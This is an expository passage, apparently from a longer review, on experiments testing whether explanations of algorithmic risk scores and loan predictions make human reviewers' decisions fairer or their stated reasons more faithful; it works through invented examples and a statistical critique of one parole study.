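This style of explanation shows when an input was decisive, which a chart of contributions can obscure, though Baum and colleagues objected to it because it hides how much an input weighed. Suppose a defendant's total is +0.05, just above the cut-off for "will reoffend", and race contributed +0.10. Race may have the shortest bar on the chart, but without it the total is −0.05 and the prediction changes. The display of weights in Dodge and colleagues' study revealed even less than such a chart, since it was identical for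 every defendant.

About a third of the participants considered race a fair or neutral input, and they did not rate the model lower when the explanation mentioned it. One participant, who had seen the corrected model, worried that a prediction without race might not reflect reality. This part of the evidence is weak because there were about 20 people for each combination of model and explanation, and the advantage of the reversal style became significant only once the researchers accounted for people's prior views.

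Reviewers' written reasons depended on what they saw on the screen. Those who saw weights argued about how much each input should count, while those who saw group percentages questioned the data. One person, told how similar defendants had turned out, complained that there were only 22. In the loan experiment, what reviewers wrote about colleges also depended on the display. A court that wants its judges to discuss how much an arrest should count can encourage this by showing them how much weight the tool gave it. But reasons that change with the display are weak evidence of what a judge would have thought without the display.

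Objections to an input also vary with politics and experience. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022) asked 329 people in the US how fair it would be for a bail algorithm to use each of eight inputs. On a seven-point scale, ratings rose by about a quarter of a point with each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or nearly one point from end to end. The 15% who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than other people, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. Working in law made no detectable difference, but only about 25 respondents worked in law.

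Liberals and conservatives nevertheless ranked the inputs in almost the same order. Both found the current charge and the adult criminal record most acceptable, followed by the juvenile record, and found age, gender and race least acceptable. The survey involved no charts or written reasons, but the shared ranking suggests a problem for accountability, which is supposed to make people think harder when they don't know their audience's views. A judge who wants a safe reason can cite the current charge without knowing those views, because almost anyone will accept it.

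In *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness* (2024), Estornell, Zhang and colleagues gave 114 people the job of recommending a hiring algorithm. The hired workers would label photographs of dogs by breed. Each person compared two of these three options, and some saw lower accuracy figures for the first two:

| Inputs | Stated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Performance on a labelling test | 88.4% |
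| The same, plus eyesight and age | 91.6% |
| The same, plus parents' occupation and income | 94.7% |

The algorithms were hypothetical, and the researchers made up the accuracy figures. People preferred the more accurate option and mostly considered it fairer too, even when it used parents' income, which respondents in an earlier survey had rated among the least relevant inputs. When they had to explain their answers, about 35% wrote nothing meaningful. The rest mentioned performance, the number of inputs or their relevance, among other things. The experiment left out race and gender, so it doesn't show that people would accept the use of those inputs in exchange for accuracy. The results do suggest that if a lender prints an accuracy figure beside the chart, reviewers may cite accuracy as their reason.

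The study also had 1,404 would-be workers, who were harder to persuade. They could share a small bonus with whoever had supposedly chosen the algorithm. Among those who had supposedly been rejected and had seen no accuracy figures, fewer shared the bonus if the algorithm had used their parents' background.

### How to test whether a reason is faithful

None of these studies tested whether people's reasons were faithful. To do so, researchers would have to vary an input at random and see whether the decision and the stated reason change together. They already do this with language models. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes a test in which researchers insert a word into a model's input. If the word changes the model's answer but the explanation does not mention it, they count the explanation as unfaithful. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies a more graded version to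 medical questions, measuring how much each concept affects the answer and comparing this with how often the explanations mention it.

A loan officer would remember a file if she saw it twice, so researchers would have to vary many inputs over many different files. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can work with people. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, that varied on nine attributes (size and kitchen quality, for example, in the case of homes). The researchers inferred from these choices how much weight each person gave each attribute, then compared the results with the weights the person reported.

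The reports were surprisingly accurate. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, while 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. Outsiders did clearly worse, even though they saw all of a person's choices and could earn money for accuracy. This counts against the strong claim that people hardly know their own reasons. But people aren't embarrassed to say that a kitchen influenced them, so the result may not carry over to a borrower's gender.

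For charts, the test needs one more step, because the college in the file and the college bar on the screen can each influence an officer. Researchers can separate these effects by recoding the model that uses college so that women's colleges get 0 and co-educational colleges get +0.45, with a starting value of −0.30. The woman who wants $12,000 still scores 44%, but her chart no longer shows a college bar. One group of officers would see the original chart with its −0.40 and the other would see the recoded one. Both charts would be correct, so the researchers wouldn't have to lie to anyone, and any difference in refusals would come from the bar alone. Forty officers with 20 such files each would provide 800 judgements, about enough to detect a rise in refusals from 50% to 60%, although repeated judgements by one person provide a little less information than independent ones.

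The researchers would then compare how much each input affected refusals with how often officers cited it. In this invented example, the officers all saw the original chart:

| Input | Effect on refusals | Citations if reasons are faithful | Citations if reasons are excuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 18 points | 30% | 45% |
| Employment | 24 points | 35% | 50% |
| Purpose | 6 points | 10% | 20% |
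| College | 15 points | 25% | 5% |
| Correlation with effect | | 0.99 | 0.66 |

Even the excuses have a correlation of 0.66, which many researchers would consider good. Officers who are honest about three ordinary inputs can hide the influence of the fourth, so the researchers should report each input separately.

They would also need more than a keyword search to classify the reasons. An officer who writes "I ignored gender" mentions gender but denies using it, so whoever classifies the reasons should record whether she treated an input as favourable, unfavourable or set aside. If she claims to have set gender aside, the researchers can check whether it affected her decisions across all her files. Empty reasons should still be counted, as citing no inputs.

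Asking reviewers for a reason on each file is probably better than asking for a summary at the end. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), people who had chosen between kidney patients could say which factors mattered more to them but not by exactly how much. Many also confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend. Their reasons for particular choices were more revealing.

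Finally, Morris and colleagues told their participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Researchers could give that instruction to a random half of the loan officers and ask the others for reasons only after each decision. If only the first group gave faithful reasons, a lender could improve its officers' reasons by changing when it asks for them, regardless of the chart's design.

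## Whether visible inputs lead to fairer decisions

For visible inputs to make decisions fairer, a reviewer who notices a suspect input must also be willing to override the model because of it, and must pick the right cases to override. A loan officer may see that the model lowered an applicant's score because she is a woman and still refuse her. Many participants in the loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues did something like this, and charts lowered their parity ratio.

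### Two early experiments

Two years before his survey of oversight policies, Ben Green tested several ways of showing people a model's advice. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, analysed the answers of 1,156 people in a bail task and 732 in a loan task. Each person read 40 real cases and estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, or that a borrower would default. More accurate estimates earned more money. One group saw only the case, and the others also saw a model's estimate in one of five forms:

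- the estimate alone
- the estimate already filled in as the answer
- the estimate after the participant had made a guess, which she could then revise
- the estimate with a list of the inputs that had notably raised or lowered it
- the estimate, followed by what really happened in the case

Showing people the list of inputs did not make them detectably more accurate than showing them the estimate alone in either task; only having them guess first did. On the bail task, where a perfect score was 1, people averaged 0.750 without the model, 0.774 with the estimate alone, and 0.782 when they guessed first. The model itself scored 0.803.

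The list did not reliably help people decide when to trust the model, either. When the model's estimates were better, participants who saw the list relied on it more in the loan task but less in the bail task. Of the ten such tests, only the loan result was favourable, so it may be due to chance.

Green and Chen could test fairness only in the bail task, because the loan data did not record race or gender. Their bail model did not use race, but participants could see each defendant's race in his profile. Suppose people without the model estimate a defendant's risk at 30% and the model estimates 50%. Participants who saw the estimate alone would have moved to about 40% if the defendant was Black, but only to about 32% if he was white. The gap was in the same direction with all five displays, although it was not statistically significant for the group that saw the list of inputs. On the study's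 other measure, that group did show a significant gap, rating Black defendants as riskier than the model did and white defendants as less risky.

A list of inputs could hardly have exposed this bias, because it came from the participants, not the model. A judge could not learn from a chart of the model's inputs that she believes a risk score of 7 more readily when the defendant is Black.

Guessing before seeing the model's estimate produced the smallest racial gaps, which fits the evidence that people think more even-handedly before they commit themselves. But part of that result comes from how Green and Chen measured it. For this group, they measured how far the model moved each person from their own first guess, which excluded any racial bias in that guess. On their other measure, which doesn't have this problem, the gap between Black and white defendants was also smaller, at 0.6 percentage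 points compared with 2.3 for people who saw the estimate alone.

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) asked 300 people to make yes-or-no predictions. Half predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and half predicted whether people had a high income. The model's explanation was a short rule listing the facts that were enough on their own to produce its prediction. Seeing the model's predictions made people more accurate on income but not on reoffending, and adding the rule had no clear benefit in either task. Participants followed correct predictions somewhat more often than wrong ones, whether or not they saw the rule.

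The participants also described their strategies at the end. Among those who had seen the model's predictions, 80 wrote about the data without mentioning the AI, 39 mentioned both, and only 16 said they mainly followed the AI. Yet on income, people with the AI did clearly better than people without it. Some of the 80 had probably used the AI's predictions without saying so.

The profiles listed race and gender, but Alufaisan and colleagues measured accuracy, not how people treated different groups. Neither experiment showed reviewers a model that visibly used a suspect input, so neither could test whether people would correct such a model.

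### The same advice with different words highlighted

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked 600 people to decide whether short online biographies belonged to professors or teachers, and paid them a small bonus for each correct answer. Everyone saw the same 14 biographies with the same AI recommendations. Six recommendations were wrong, all in line with gender stereotypes. The AI labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

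A third of the participants saw no explanation. The rest saw highlighted words that had influenced the AI. The researchers had trained two models with different vocabularies. One used words that predict gender, including pronouns and "husband" but also "dance" and "engineering". The other used words that predict the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so participants got identical advice and only the apparent reasons for it differed.

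People who saw gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.5 for people who saw job-related words. They also overrode its recommendations more often. Among participants who saw explanations, those who rated the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those who rated it most fair overrode 31%.

Their decisions did not become more accurate. Participants were right 59% of the time without explanations, 58% with gendered words and 57% with job-related words, differences that were not statistically significant. Without explanations, they mistook 41% of the women professors and 22% of the men professors for teachers, a gap of about 19 points, but with gendered words the gap narrowed to about 10 points.

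The number of overrides and the quality of overrides are different things, as a loan example shows. Suppose a model recommends refusing 100 women, of whom 50 would in fact repay. The officer can't tell which 50, so whenever she overrides the model she is choosing at random. Seeing a bar for gender makes her override twice as often:

| | She overrides 20% | She overrides 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 10 | 20 |
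| Approved, would not repay | 10 | 20 |
| Refused, would repay | 40 | 30 |
| Refused, would not repay | 40 | 30 |
| Total mistakes | 50 | 50 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 80% | 60% |

If she refuses half of the men who would repay, the gap in approval rates between men and women who would repay falls from 30 points to 10. She approves ten more women who will repay, but also ten more who will fall behind on a $12,000 loan, so an auditor who checks only the gap would wrongly conclude that the chart had taught her to spot the model's mistakes.

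This could still be a reasonable policy. If an officer knows that a model underrates women but not which women, leaning in their favour is better than doing nothing. But participants in the study leaned according to which words they saw, even though the AI's mistakes were the same in both groups. With job-related words on the screen, they corrected fewer of the mistakes about men, and the gaps between women and men were wider than without any explanation.

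A lender whose model used gender could therefore draw fewer objections from its reviewers by switching to proxies that sound relevant to the job. The result is tentative because several of the changes in overriding were only marginally significant. Participants also saw either only gendered words or only job-related words, whereas a real chart would usually mix the two.

### When race is on the screen

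Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, tested a model that openly used race. Their analysis included 459 participants, who acted as travel agents bidding for one-night stays in New York. Each host had a secret minimum price. If the bid was high enough, the agent earned half the difference between the client's budget and the bid, so it paid to guess the minimum closely.

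Most participants saw an AI's prediction of that minimum for their first ten listings. The AI was either a model that the researchers had trained to treat Black and white hosts alike or one without that constraint. Some participants also saw each input coloured red if it had raised the predicted price and blue if it had lowered it. With the unconstrained model, these participants could see that a Black host's race had lowered the predicted price.

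Explanations made the bids less equal. Two of the ten listings were nearly identical except for the host's race, and participants saw them one after the other. Without explanations, the median difference between the two bids was zero. With explanations, participants bid less for the Black host's listing, by 3.6% of the client's budget, or about $7 out of $200. Over all ten listings, explanations increased the difference in favour of white hosts from 1.1% to 2.3%. The choice of model had a much larger effect than the explanations did. The difference across the ten listings was 0.4% with the constrained model and 8.2% with the other model.

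Wang and colleagues suggest that the colours may have led people to justify the AI's use of race as reflecting a real pattern in the market. In their data, Black hosts did charge less than white hosts for comparable listings, averaging $135 against $162. The researchers paid participants to predict prices, so participants who disliked using race still lost money by ignoring it. Similarly, women repaid less often in the data used for Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment. A loan officer with a sales target may face the same incentive, but a judge receives no bonus for predicting correctly.

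People resist a biased model to some extent, even without an explanation. Participants' bids were less biased than the AI's predictions. On a real recruiting platform, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters who reviewed an AI's list of candidates raised its gender fairness score from at most 0.699 to 0.791, slightly below the 0.813 that recruiters reached by searching on their own.

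After ten listings, Wang and colleagues took the AI away and asked participants for ten more bids. Fairness no longer differed significantly between any of the groups, including the one that had never had an AI. The researchers suggest this may be because participants had not yet learned whether their bids had succeeded, or because ten listings were too few to learn from. The result is somewhat reassuring for a court that withdraws a biased tool. But the explanations had not made participants more watchful either, and people who had never seen the AI were already bidding almost equally, which left little room for improvement.

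### Parole decisions and the effect of chance

The parole experiment by Daish and colleagues produced the most encouraging result. Its charts showed how biased the AI was against one racial group and how much each input contributed to that bias. Each of the 48 participants decided some cases unaided, some with an AI's advice, and some with both advice and charts, in varying order. For each person and condition, the researchers calculated the gap between the percentages of Black and white candidates denied parole. The average gap was 27.1 percentage points unaided, 18.8 with advice, and 14.4 with advice and charts.

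However, participants made only 8 decisions unaided, compared with 16 with advice and 32 with charts. Half of the candidates in each set were Black, so changing one decision moves the gap by 25 points in the smallest set but by only about 6 in the largest. Small sets therefore tend to produce larger gaps even when the reviewer is unbiased.

To see how large, imagine a reviewer who flips a coin for every candidate. (This calculation is independent of the paper and is not one that Daish and colleagues made.) Let *n* be the number of candidates of each race. The number of Black candidates denied minus the number of white candidates denied is the same as

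(Black candidates denied + white candidates approved) − *n*

With a fair coin, the sum in brackets is simply the number of heads in 2*n* flips. The average distance between that number and *n*, divided by *n* to turn it into a gap between percentages, is:

C(2*n*, *n*) / 4^*n*

Here C(2*n*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* things from 2*n*. For four candidates of each race it is 70, so the gap is 70/256, or 27.3 points.

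| | Unaided | AI advice | AI advice and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Candidates of each race (*n*) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| C(2*n*, *n*) / 4^*n* | 70 / 256 | 12,870 / 65,536 | 601,080,390 / 4,294,967,296 |
| Average gap from coin flips | 27.3 points | 19.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Average race gap in the study | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Average gap between men and women in the study | 22.9 points | 18.8 points | 11.7 points |

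The race gaps in the study are almost exactly what coin flips would produce. The last row shows that the gap between men and women fell too, even though the charts dealt only with race and nobody told participants that the AI might be biased by gender. We would expect both gaps to fall if the improvement came mostly from counting more decisions. Daish and colleagues say it remains unclear why people behaved more fairly.

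The problem arises because the researchers ignored the direction of each person's gap, which was reasonable because opposite biases would otherwise cancel out. But a gap without a direction can never be less than zero, so random variation always looks like bias. Wang and colleagues avoided this by keeping the direction of each gap, and Schoeffer and colleagues avoided it by averaging the error rates of about 200 people before subtracting one average from the other.

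Daish and colleagues did consider the unequal numbers. They report running a simulation with synthetic data before the study and finding the resulting variability "non-significant". If they simulated only the size of the gaps, that result is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. If they also included the direction, the simulation would not have shown a problem, because the gaps would average zero for someone who decides by coin flip, however many decisions he makes.

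Participants were right about 60% of the time in every condition, which suggests they were not flipping coins. A reviewer who denies parole less often has smaller gaps by chance (about 24.7 points over eight decisions if he denies 30% of candidates at random), though his gaps still shrink as he decides more cases. In the chart condition, participants differed from one another more than coin-flippers would, with a standard deviation of 16.3 points against 10.8, so some of them may well have treated the two races differently even with the charts in front of them.

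Small numbers may also explain another improvement in the study. The share of parole denials that were correct, meaning the candidate did reoffend, rose from 45% when participants worked unaided to 63% when they had charts. But half of the candidates reoffended and unaided participants were 60% accurate, so more than half of their denials must have been correct overall. The 45% figure probably comes from averaging the percentages of individual participants who had each denied parole only a few times.

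Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that many common measures of how unevenly a model performs across groups exaggerate the differences, especially when some groups are small. In one real dataset, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer did after correction. The same problem would be even easier to fix in the parole data. Someone with access to the data could draw eight decisions per person from each condition, balanced by race and outcome, and compare the gaps again. If the charts helped, the gap would still be smaller with them.

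Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because the charts did not describe any model. The researchers generated the bars with random numbers, making half of the charts show high bias and half low bias. They also balanced the AI's advice so that it was right as often as wrong and favoured neither race. This let them control what participants saw, but it left no real bias to correct, so a participant who adjusted for the bias on the chart would have been adjusting for noise. At best, such an experiment can show that reminding people of bias makes them more even-handed.

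### Why the results differ

The experiments are difficult to combine because they tested different kinds of bias and defined fairness differently:

| Experiment | The bias in question | How the researchers measured fairness | Result with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | The participants' own, when using a model without race | Whether advice affected estimates for Black and white defendants equally | Uneven treatment remained |
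| Schoeffer and colleagues | An AI's stereotyped mistakes | Gap in error rates between women and men | Narrower with gendered words, wider with job-related words |
| Wang and colleagues | A model that could lower prices for Black hosts | Gap in bids, as a share of the budget | Slightly wider |
| Daish and colleagues | A simulated bias against one race | Gap in parole denials, ignoring its direction | Narrower, by about as much as chance predicts |

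Whether visible inputs appear to make decisions fairer can depend on how fairness is measured. Suppose an agent bids $150 to a Black host whose minimum is $135 and $150 to a white host whose minimum is $162. If the budgets are equal, she has been perfectly fair on the measure that Wang and colleagues used. But only the Black host gets a guest, so there would be a large gap on a measure based on successful bookings. If she bids each host's exact minimum, both get a guest, but the bids are unequal. An explanation that made her better at guessing prices would therefore look harmful on the first measure and helpful on the second.

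How a reviewer can correct a bias depends on the kind of bias. If a chart shows a bar for gender, the reviewer can subtract it. Without that bar, the woman who asked for $12,000 and a man with the same file both have a predicted 54% chance of repaying. But if this is the right remedy, the lender can program it into the model and does not need an officer to notice the bias.

A proxy such as the applicant's college requires more judgment from the officer, because it may help predict repayment. To decide how much weight it deserves, the officer would need to know whether women from that college repay more often than the model predicts, which a chart of the applicant's inputs doesn't show.

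Participants also got little guidance. Daish and colleagues showed them a video on how to read the charts and told them to consider all the available information, which is not an instruction to correct for bias. Participants in the bail, biography and rental experiments earned money for correct predictions. Participants in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment learned about the 80% rule, but many still didn't know which predictions to overturn. All these participants were members of the public, so the field experiments with loan staff separately test how people behave when lending is their job.

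Schoeffer and colleagues propose telling reviewers how fairly a model treats individuals or groups, instead of leaving them to infer it from the inputs. Daish and colleagues tried a version of this with invented figures. A better test would use a real model's error rates, give every participant the same number of cases in each condition, and tell a random half of the participants what to do when the figures show a bias. They might be told, for example, to look again at every woman from a women's college whose score falls just below the cut-off. Researchers could then count how many of the extra approvals went to women who repaid.

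## Whether reviewers choose to look

In most of the experiments so far, participants saw the explanation whether or not they wanted it. At work, a loan officer may see only "44%" and a link to the chart, and she can ignore the link. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, the economist Alex Chan (2026) gave people that choice. Those who earned more when loans were repaid were keener to see the AI's prediction but less keen to see the reasons for it.

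### Two borrowers and a $10,000 loan

*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that Chan recruited 2,512 people online to act as loan officers for a private US lender. They reviewed pairs of $10,000 loan requests from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. An AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund one borrower, or override it and approve both. The borrowers were real, and the lender would carry out the decisions of randomly selected participants.

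Some participants had a fixed bonus of $0.50, and others had a bonus of $1.00 that depended on repayment, as Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, reports. The plan that Chan (2025), in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, registered beforehand had several further variations:

- Some participants always saw an explanation, some never did, and the rest could choose.
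- Some of those who could choose got a hint that the AI might use financial factors, some got a hint that it might use demographics, and some got no hint.
- Most profiles gave the borrowers' race and gender. In a comparison group, the profiles instead gave whether each borrower's phone number was odd or even.

The explanation sometimes only vaguely described how such models work. At its fullest, it listed the contributions of financial inputs, race and gender. Chan calculated these with SHAP, a method for models too complex to read directly. SHAP averages how much an input changes the prediction across all combinations of the other inputs.

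In Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Chan planned to offer a choice about the ratings to only a quarter of participants, so the two figures partly describe different people. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the ratings. But they were 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation, and about 10 points more likely when the experiment drew attention to checking for fairness. This difference almost disappeared when phone numbers replaced race and gender, and it shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial.

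The explanations people avoided could have changed their decisions. When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points (40.6%) more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. That implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%, so roughly three in four people still followed the AI after learning that race and gender had affected its prediction.

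In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, seeing a gender bar moved people's predictions towards the model's bias. The difference may be because those participants only predicted repayment, whereas Chan's decided who got the money. Altiorem reports that the effect on overrides remained when Chan controlled for participants' beliefs about accuracy, which suggests that participants did not override the AI only because they doubted its forecast. Overriding was also unusually easy in Chan's experiment, because approving the second borrower took nothing away from the first.

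### Wilful ignorance and its rivals

In Chan's interpretation, many of these people did not want to know. Suppose an officer earns a bonus if a loan is repaid. If she opens the explanation and finds that the AI marked the borrower down for being a woman, she must either risk the bonus or knowingly go along with discrimination. If she doesn't open it, she can follow the AI and tell herself that she had no reason to object. Economists call this "moral wiggle room". Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, model a person who cares about her self-image and show that ignorance can be an excuse for her even when she chose it.

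Laziness doesn't account well for these results. Participants with money at stake made more effort to see the ratings, and explanations about phone numbers are no quicker to read than others. Higher stakes don't generally make people careless with AI advice, either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2024), people made better decisions with AI advice when each wrong answer reduced their bonus.

Participants might also have thought the explanation useless, but this doesn't seem to account for the effect of the bonus. With one borrower below 10% and the other above 90%, a participant who cared only about her bonus had little more to learn about who would repay. That was equally true when the profiles listed phone numbers, yet in that case the bonus made hardly any difference.

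Curiosity is harder to rule out. Perhaps participants with a fixed bonus were curious about fairness, and participants with a repayment bonus were too busy thinking about money to be curious. Nobody would then be avoiding anything. These invented viewing rates show how both accounts could produce the same gap:

| | Phone numbers, fixed bonus | Phone numbers, repayment bonus | Race and gender, fixed bonus | Race and gender, repayment bonus |
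|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilful ignorance | 45% | 45% | 45% | 35% |
| Less curiosity | 45% | 45% | 55% | 45% |

In both rows, the bonus makes no difference with phone numbers and a difference of 10 points with race and gender. The rows differ in whether people with a repayment bonus look *less* when the profiles list race and gender than when they list phone numbers. The gap between bonuses alone cannot distinguish the two accounts, but Chan's data can, because the design includes all four groups.

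A more general reason for caution comes from *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023), which tested whether people in experiments of this kind avoid information in order to look good to themselves or others. Exley and Kessler added control conditions that removed image concerns but left the choice otherwise almost unchanged. Across 6,421 participants, image concerns mattered, but substantially less than one might have expected. An earlier version of the paper, with 4,626 participants, put their role at less than half of what the usual method suggests.

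Chan's phone-number group is a similar control, but removing race and gender also removes a reason to be curious. More than half of participants skipped, and the repayment bonus accounts for only about nine percentage points of that. The evidence suggests that some people avoid explanations that could embarrass them, but it would be wrong to say that most people who don't look are wilfully ignorant.

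Choosing not to know is also a poor excuse in other people's eyes. Chan let participants reduce someone else's bonus by paying one cent for each dollar they took away. Altiorem reports that they took 13.3% of earnings from people with a repayment bonus who had accepted a biased recommendation. Penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender affected the recommendation. In an interview for Harvard Business School AI Institute's *D^3 Associates Spotlight Series*, Chan suggested that people may prefer opaque systems because opacity protects them from scrutiny or responsibility. The penalties suggest that it protects them only if nobody finds out that they could have seen an explanation.

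### Wanting an explanation less when it is worth more

Some people may skip explanations because they misjudge how useful the explanations are. In *Value of AI Explanations*, Chan (2025) registered a second experiment, planned for 1,000 people, in which fairness played no part. Participants predicted whether a past applicant had repaid a loan that the AI had labelled high risk. They could bid for a one-line explanation naming the main input behind the label. Under the standard bidding method used, a participant paid a randomly drawn price if her bid was at least that high, so she gained nothing by bidding less than the explanation was worth to her.

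Each participant bid twice. Before the second bid, she read a private note saying that the applicant's two-year employment gap was due to an accredited training programme, not a job loss. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant dismissal, so it could have misjudged this applicant.

To see why the note makes the explanation more valuable, suppose that a correct prediction earns $1, and that either the gap or a low income produced the label, with equal probability. The percentages are invented:

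| | Chance of default if the gap produced the label | Chance of default if income produced it | Correct without the explanation | Correct with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| After the note | 30% | 80% | 55% | 75% |

Before the note, the participant should predict default whatever the explanation shows, so seeing it cannot earn her anything. After the note, her best prediction depends on which input produced the label. If it was the gap, the AI was probably wrong and she should predict repayment, which is correct 70% of the time. If it was income, the note is irrelevant and she should still predict default, which is correct 80% of the time. With the explanation, she can tell the two cases apart and is correct 75% of the time on average. Without it, the chance of default is the average of 30% and 80%, so she predicts default and is correct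 55% of the time. The explanation is therefore worth 20 cents after the note.

Participants' bids instead fell by 25.6% after the note, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Bids rose, by 23.7%, only among participants whom Chan had guided through the two cases. The others may have felt that the note had already dealt with the gap, although it explained what the gap meant but not whether the AI had relied on it.

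Part of the fall in bids could have come from bidding a second time, because the note always came second and curiosity may wear off. Repetition can't explain why the guided group's bids rose, but the guidance may have raised them partly by hinting that the explanation was worth buying. Chan's design can test this because some participants would see the explanation only after their prediction was final, when it could satisfy curiosity but not help them earn money. If the guidance worked by teaching people the logic, it should have raised bids only among those who could still use the explanation.

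Real reviewers often have information that the model lacks. A judge who learns that the defendant was in hospital on the court date he missed has the same kind of private information, and Chan's result suggests that it may make her less inclined to ask how much the missed date added to his score. A short tutorial could help with this mistake, but it would do little for an officer who prefers not to know.

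### What people believe after looking

People who look at an explanation can still learn from it selectively. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, asked 153 professionals from the German property industry how much a flat's city, its balcony and the share of Green voters in its district added to the price per square metre. The professionals then priced eight flats, some with no help, some with an AI's predictions, and some with both the predictions and how much each of the three inputs had contributed to them. Afterwards, they all stated their beliefs again.

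People learned nothing measurable from predictions alone. Those who saw only predictions changed their beliefs by €165 on average, compared with €166 for those who had no help. Those who saw the contributions changed their beliefs by €299 on average, and moved towards the AI's figures.

The professionals changed their beliefs more when the AI agreed with them about whether an input raised or lowered the price. The researchers estimate that each €100 of displayed contribution shifted a belief by about €47 if the AI agreed on the direction and by about €30 if it disagreed. For confident beliefs, the figures were about €45 and €15. Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias and argue that confidence makes it stronger, though the evidence for the role of confidence is weaker. The extra effect of agreement was statistically significant only for confident beliefs, but the gap between this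 effect and the one for less confident beliefs was only about 1.6 standard errors (treating the two estimates as independent), which could be chance.

The researchers' other experiment is closer to lending. In an investment game, 607 members of the public decided whether to trust borrowers with money after reading ten facts about each, mostly personality traits. They did this first without help, then with an AI's predictions (with or without explanations), and finally without help again.

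At first, participants relied most on how agreeable a borrower was. The explanations showed that agreeableness hardly affected the AI's predictions, and participants gave it 45% less weight while the explanations were on the screen. They went back to relying on it once the explanations were gone. Competitiveness already counted against borrowers in both the participants' judgments and the AI's predictions, and the explanations more than doubled the weight participants gave it, even in the final round.

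This made their decisions worse. Participants who saw both predictions and explanations made the more profitable choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who saw only predictions. When the AI predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay, participants refused to invest 46.5% of the time with explanations and 21.2% without. They seem to have focused so much on one bar that they overlooked the total.

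One of the ten facts was gender. In the 2021 version of *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer and colleagues reported that explanations made gender count for more, to the disadvantage of men. The published version does not draw that conclusion, because only one of the two groups had given gender significant weight before seeing any AI. So it is still only a reasonable guess that an officer who already believes women are worse borrowers would take the gender bar in a chart as proof, while a colleague without that belief would learn less from the same chart.

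People also apply what they learn from seeing contributions to cases where it may not hold. The property professionals had seen contributions for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne, then priced one without help in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern city with a very different market. When the district had few Green voters, those who had seen the contributions priced the flat at €3,140 per square metre on average, compared with €5,141 among those who had seen only predictions. An officer who studied the charts last month may therefore apply what she learned to a file whose chart she never opens.

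### Available, opened and used

A lender can meet a legal duty to make explanations available without showing that its officers used them. Suppose a lender's model marks down borrowers for race or gender in 1,000 files, and each file links to an explanation that shows this. If officers behaved like Chan's participants, they would open about 450 of the explanations, though the lender could truthfully report that all 1,000 were available. If overrides rose by 7.4 percentage points in the files where officers opened the explanation, about 33 decisions would change, compared with 74 if officers had to open all of them.

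The figure of 33 assumes that officers who choose to look respond as strongly as everyone else. Those officers may care more about fairness, in which case the figure is too low. But the officers with the most to gain from following the model would be the least likely to look.

Showing the explanation on every screen removes the choice, but it risks the side effects that Goyal and colleagues and Bauer and colleagues found. Altiorem mentions giving auditors access as another option. An auditor whose pay does not depend on repayment has less reason to avoid the explanations, and can open the ones the officer did not.

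A lender could at least record whether and when an officer opened the explanation. If she opened it before deciding, it may have influenced her, but if she opened it after clicking "refuse", she was probably looking for something to write. An officer who knows the lender counts clicks can open every explanation without reading any, so before showing her the decision buttons, the lender might occasionally ask which input lowered the score most.

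The same record helps check stated reasons. Suppose an officer writes that she considered how heavily the model weighed the applicant's college and found that weight reasonable. If she never opened the explanation for that file, she cannot have seen the weight.

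## Judges and pretrial risk assessments

A judge can see how a risk assessment reached its score only if the developer has published that information. COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), two tools that US criminal courts use, differ sharply in how much their developers have disclosed.

### A secret formula and a published one

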